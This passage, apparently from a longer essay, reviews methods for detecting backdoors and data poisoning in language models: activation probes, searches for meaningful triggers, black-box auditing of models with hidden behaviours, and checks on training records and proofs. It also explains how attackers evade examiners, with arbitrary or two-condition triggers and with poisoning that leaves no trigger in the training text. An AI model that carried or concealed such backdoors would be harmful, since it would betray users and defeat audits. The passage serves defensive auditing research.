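Another method looks much more accurate but solves an easier problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether an input will set off a backdoor. The paper reports a score of more than 99 per cent on one known backdoored model, meaning that the probe almost always rated an input with the trigger as more suspicious than one without it. A probe could therefore raise an alarm when an attacker uses a backdoor, but it doesn't help an examiner find a trigger that nobody has typed yet.

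Finding the trigger remains hard even for an examiner that knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, looked for triggers with a meaning, such as information that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that, for language models that classify text, several older methods could reconstruct a one-token trigger in some settings but fell much further behind the best method when the trigger was a three-token phrase.

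### Searching with questions alone

Developers usually keep the weights of commercial models secret, so an outside examiner often has to rely on well-chosen questions. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models that have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, and an AI agent that tries to uncover them. The agent did best when a second model generated varied prompts for it, and less well when it used tools that inspect a model's internals. This is encouraging for Gonçalves's machine examiner, although a hidden behaviour that appears in many conversations is much easier to find than one that requires an exact string.

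Meaningful triggers are also easier to guess than random letters. If a backdoor depends on the year, an examiner can set the date in its prompts to each of the next hundred years and ask the same questions. It could do the same with the names of companies, programming languages and political topics. Even 10,000 such conditions are manageable if one question is enough to reveal the behaviour.

An attacker can evade an examiner that tries each condition separately by planting a backdoor that needs two conditions at once. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' models gives politically slanted answers only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Ten thousand conditions make about 50 million pairs to test.

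Gonçalves's claim about poisoning is therefore true only of damage that ordinary questions or an informed search can find. An examiner that covers a subject thoroughly should detect a topic on which poisoning has ruined the answers, and has a reasonable chance of detecting a backdoor with an obvious trigger. It can't rule out a backdoor with a specific, arbitrary trigger. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because adding one random letter to the trigger takes the attacker almost no effort and makes the examiner's search 26 times as long.

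### Checking the training as well as the model

An examiner that can't rule out a backdoor by testing can ask for evidence about how the developer trained the model, such as records of where each document came from. If somebody later discovers a trigger, the developer can search the data for it, use the records to find out who supplied the affected documents, and check other models trained on material from the same source. Without a known trigger, 250 poisoned documents would still be hard to spot. Souly and colleagues' largest training set would have contained about 155 million clean documents if they were as long as the poisoned ones.

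Searching the training data for a trigger works only if the trigger appears there. Souly and colleagues cite a method that can teach a model a secret response without including either the response or the prompt that triggers it in the training text.

Records also don't prove that the developer trained the model as it claims. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adapting interactive proofs for this purpose. The developer would prove to the examiner that it ran an agreed training method on agreed data, using random numbers supplied by the examiner so that the developer couldn't rig them. This would stop the backdoors in their second guarantee, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The examiner must also know in advance which training method is right, which is unrealistic when the developer is selling its expertise. And if the agreed data contain poisoned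 documents, the developer can prove that it followed the agreed procedure and still deliver a model with a backdoor.
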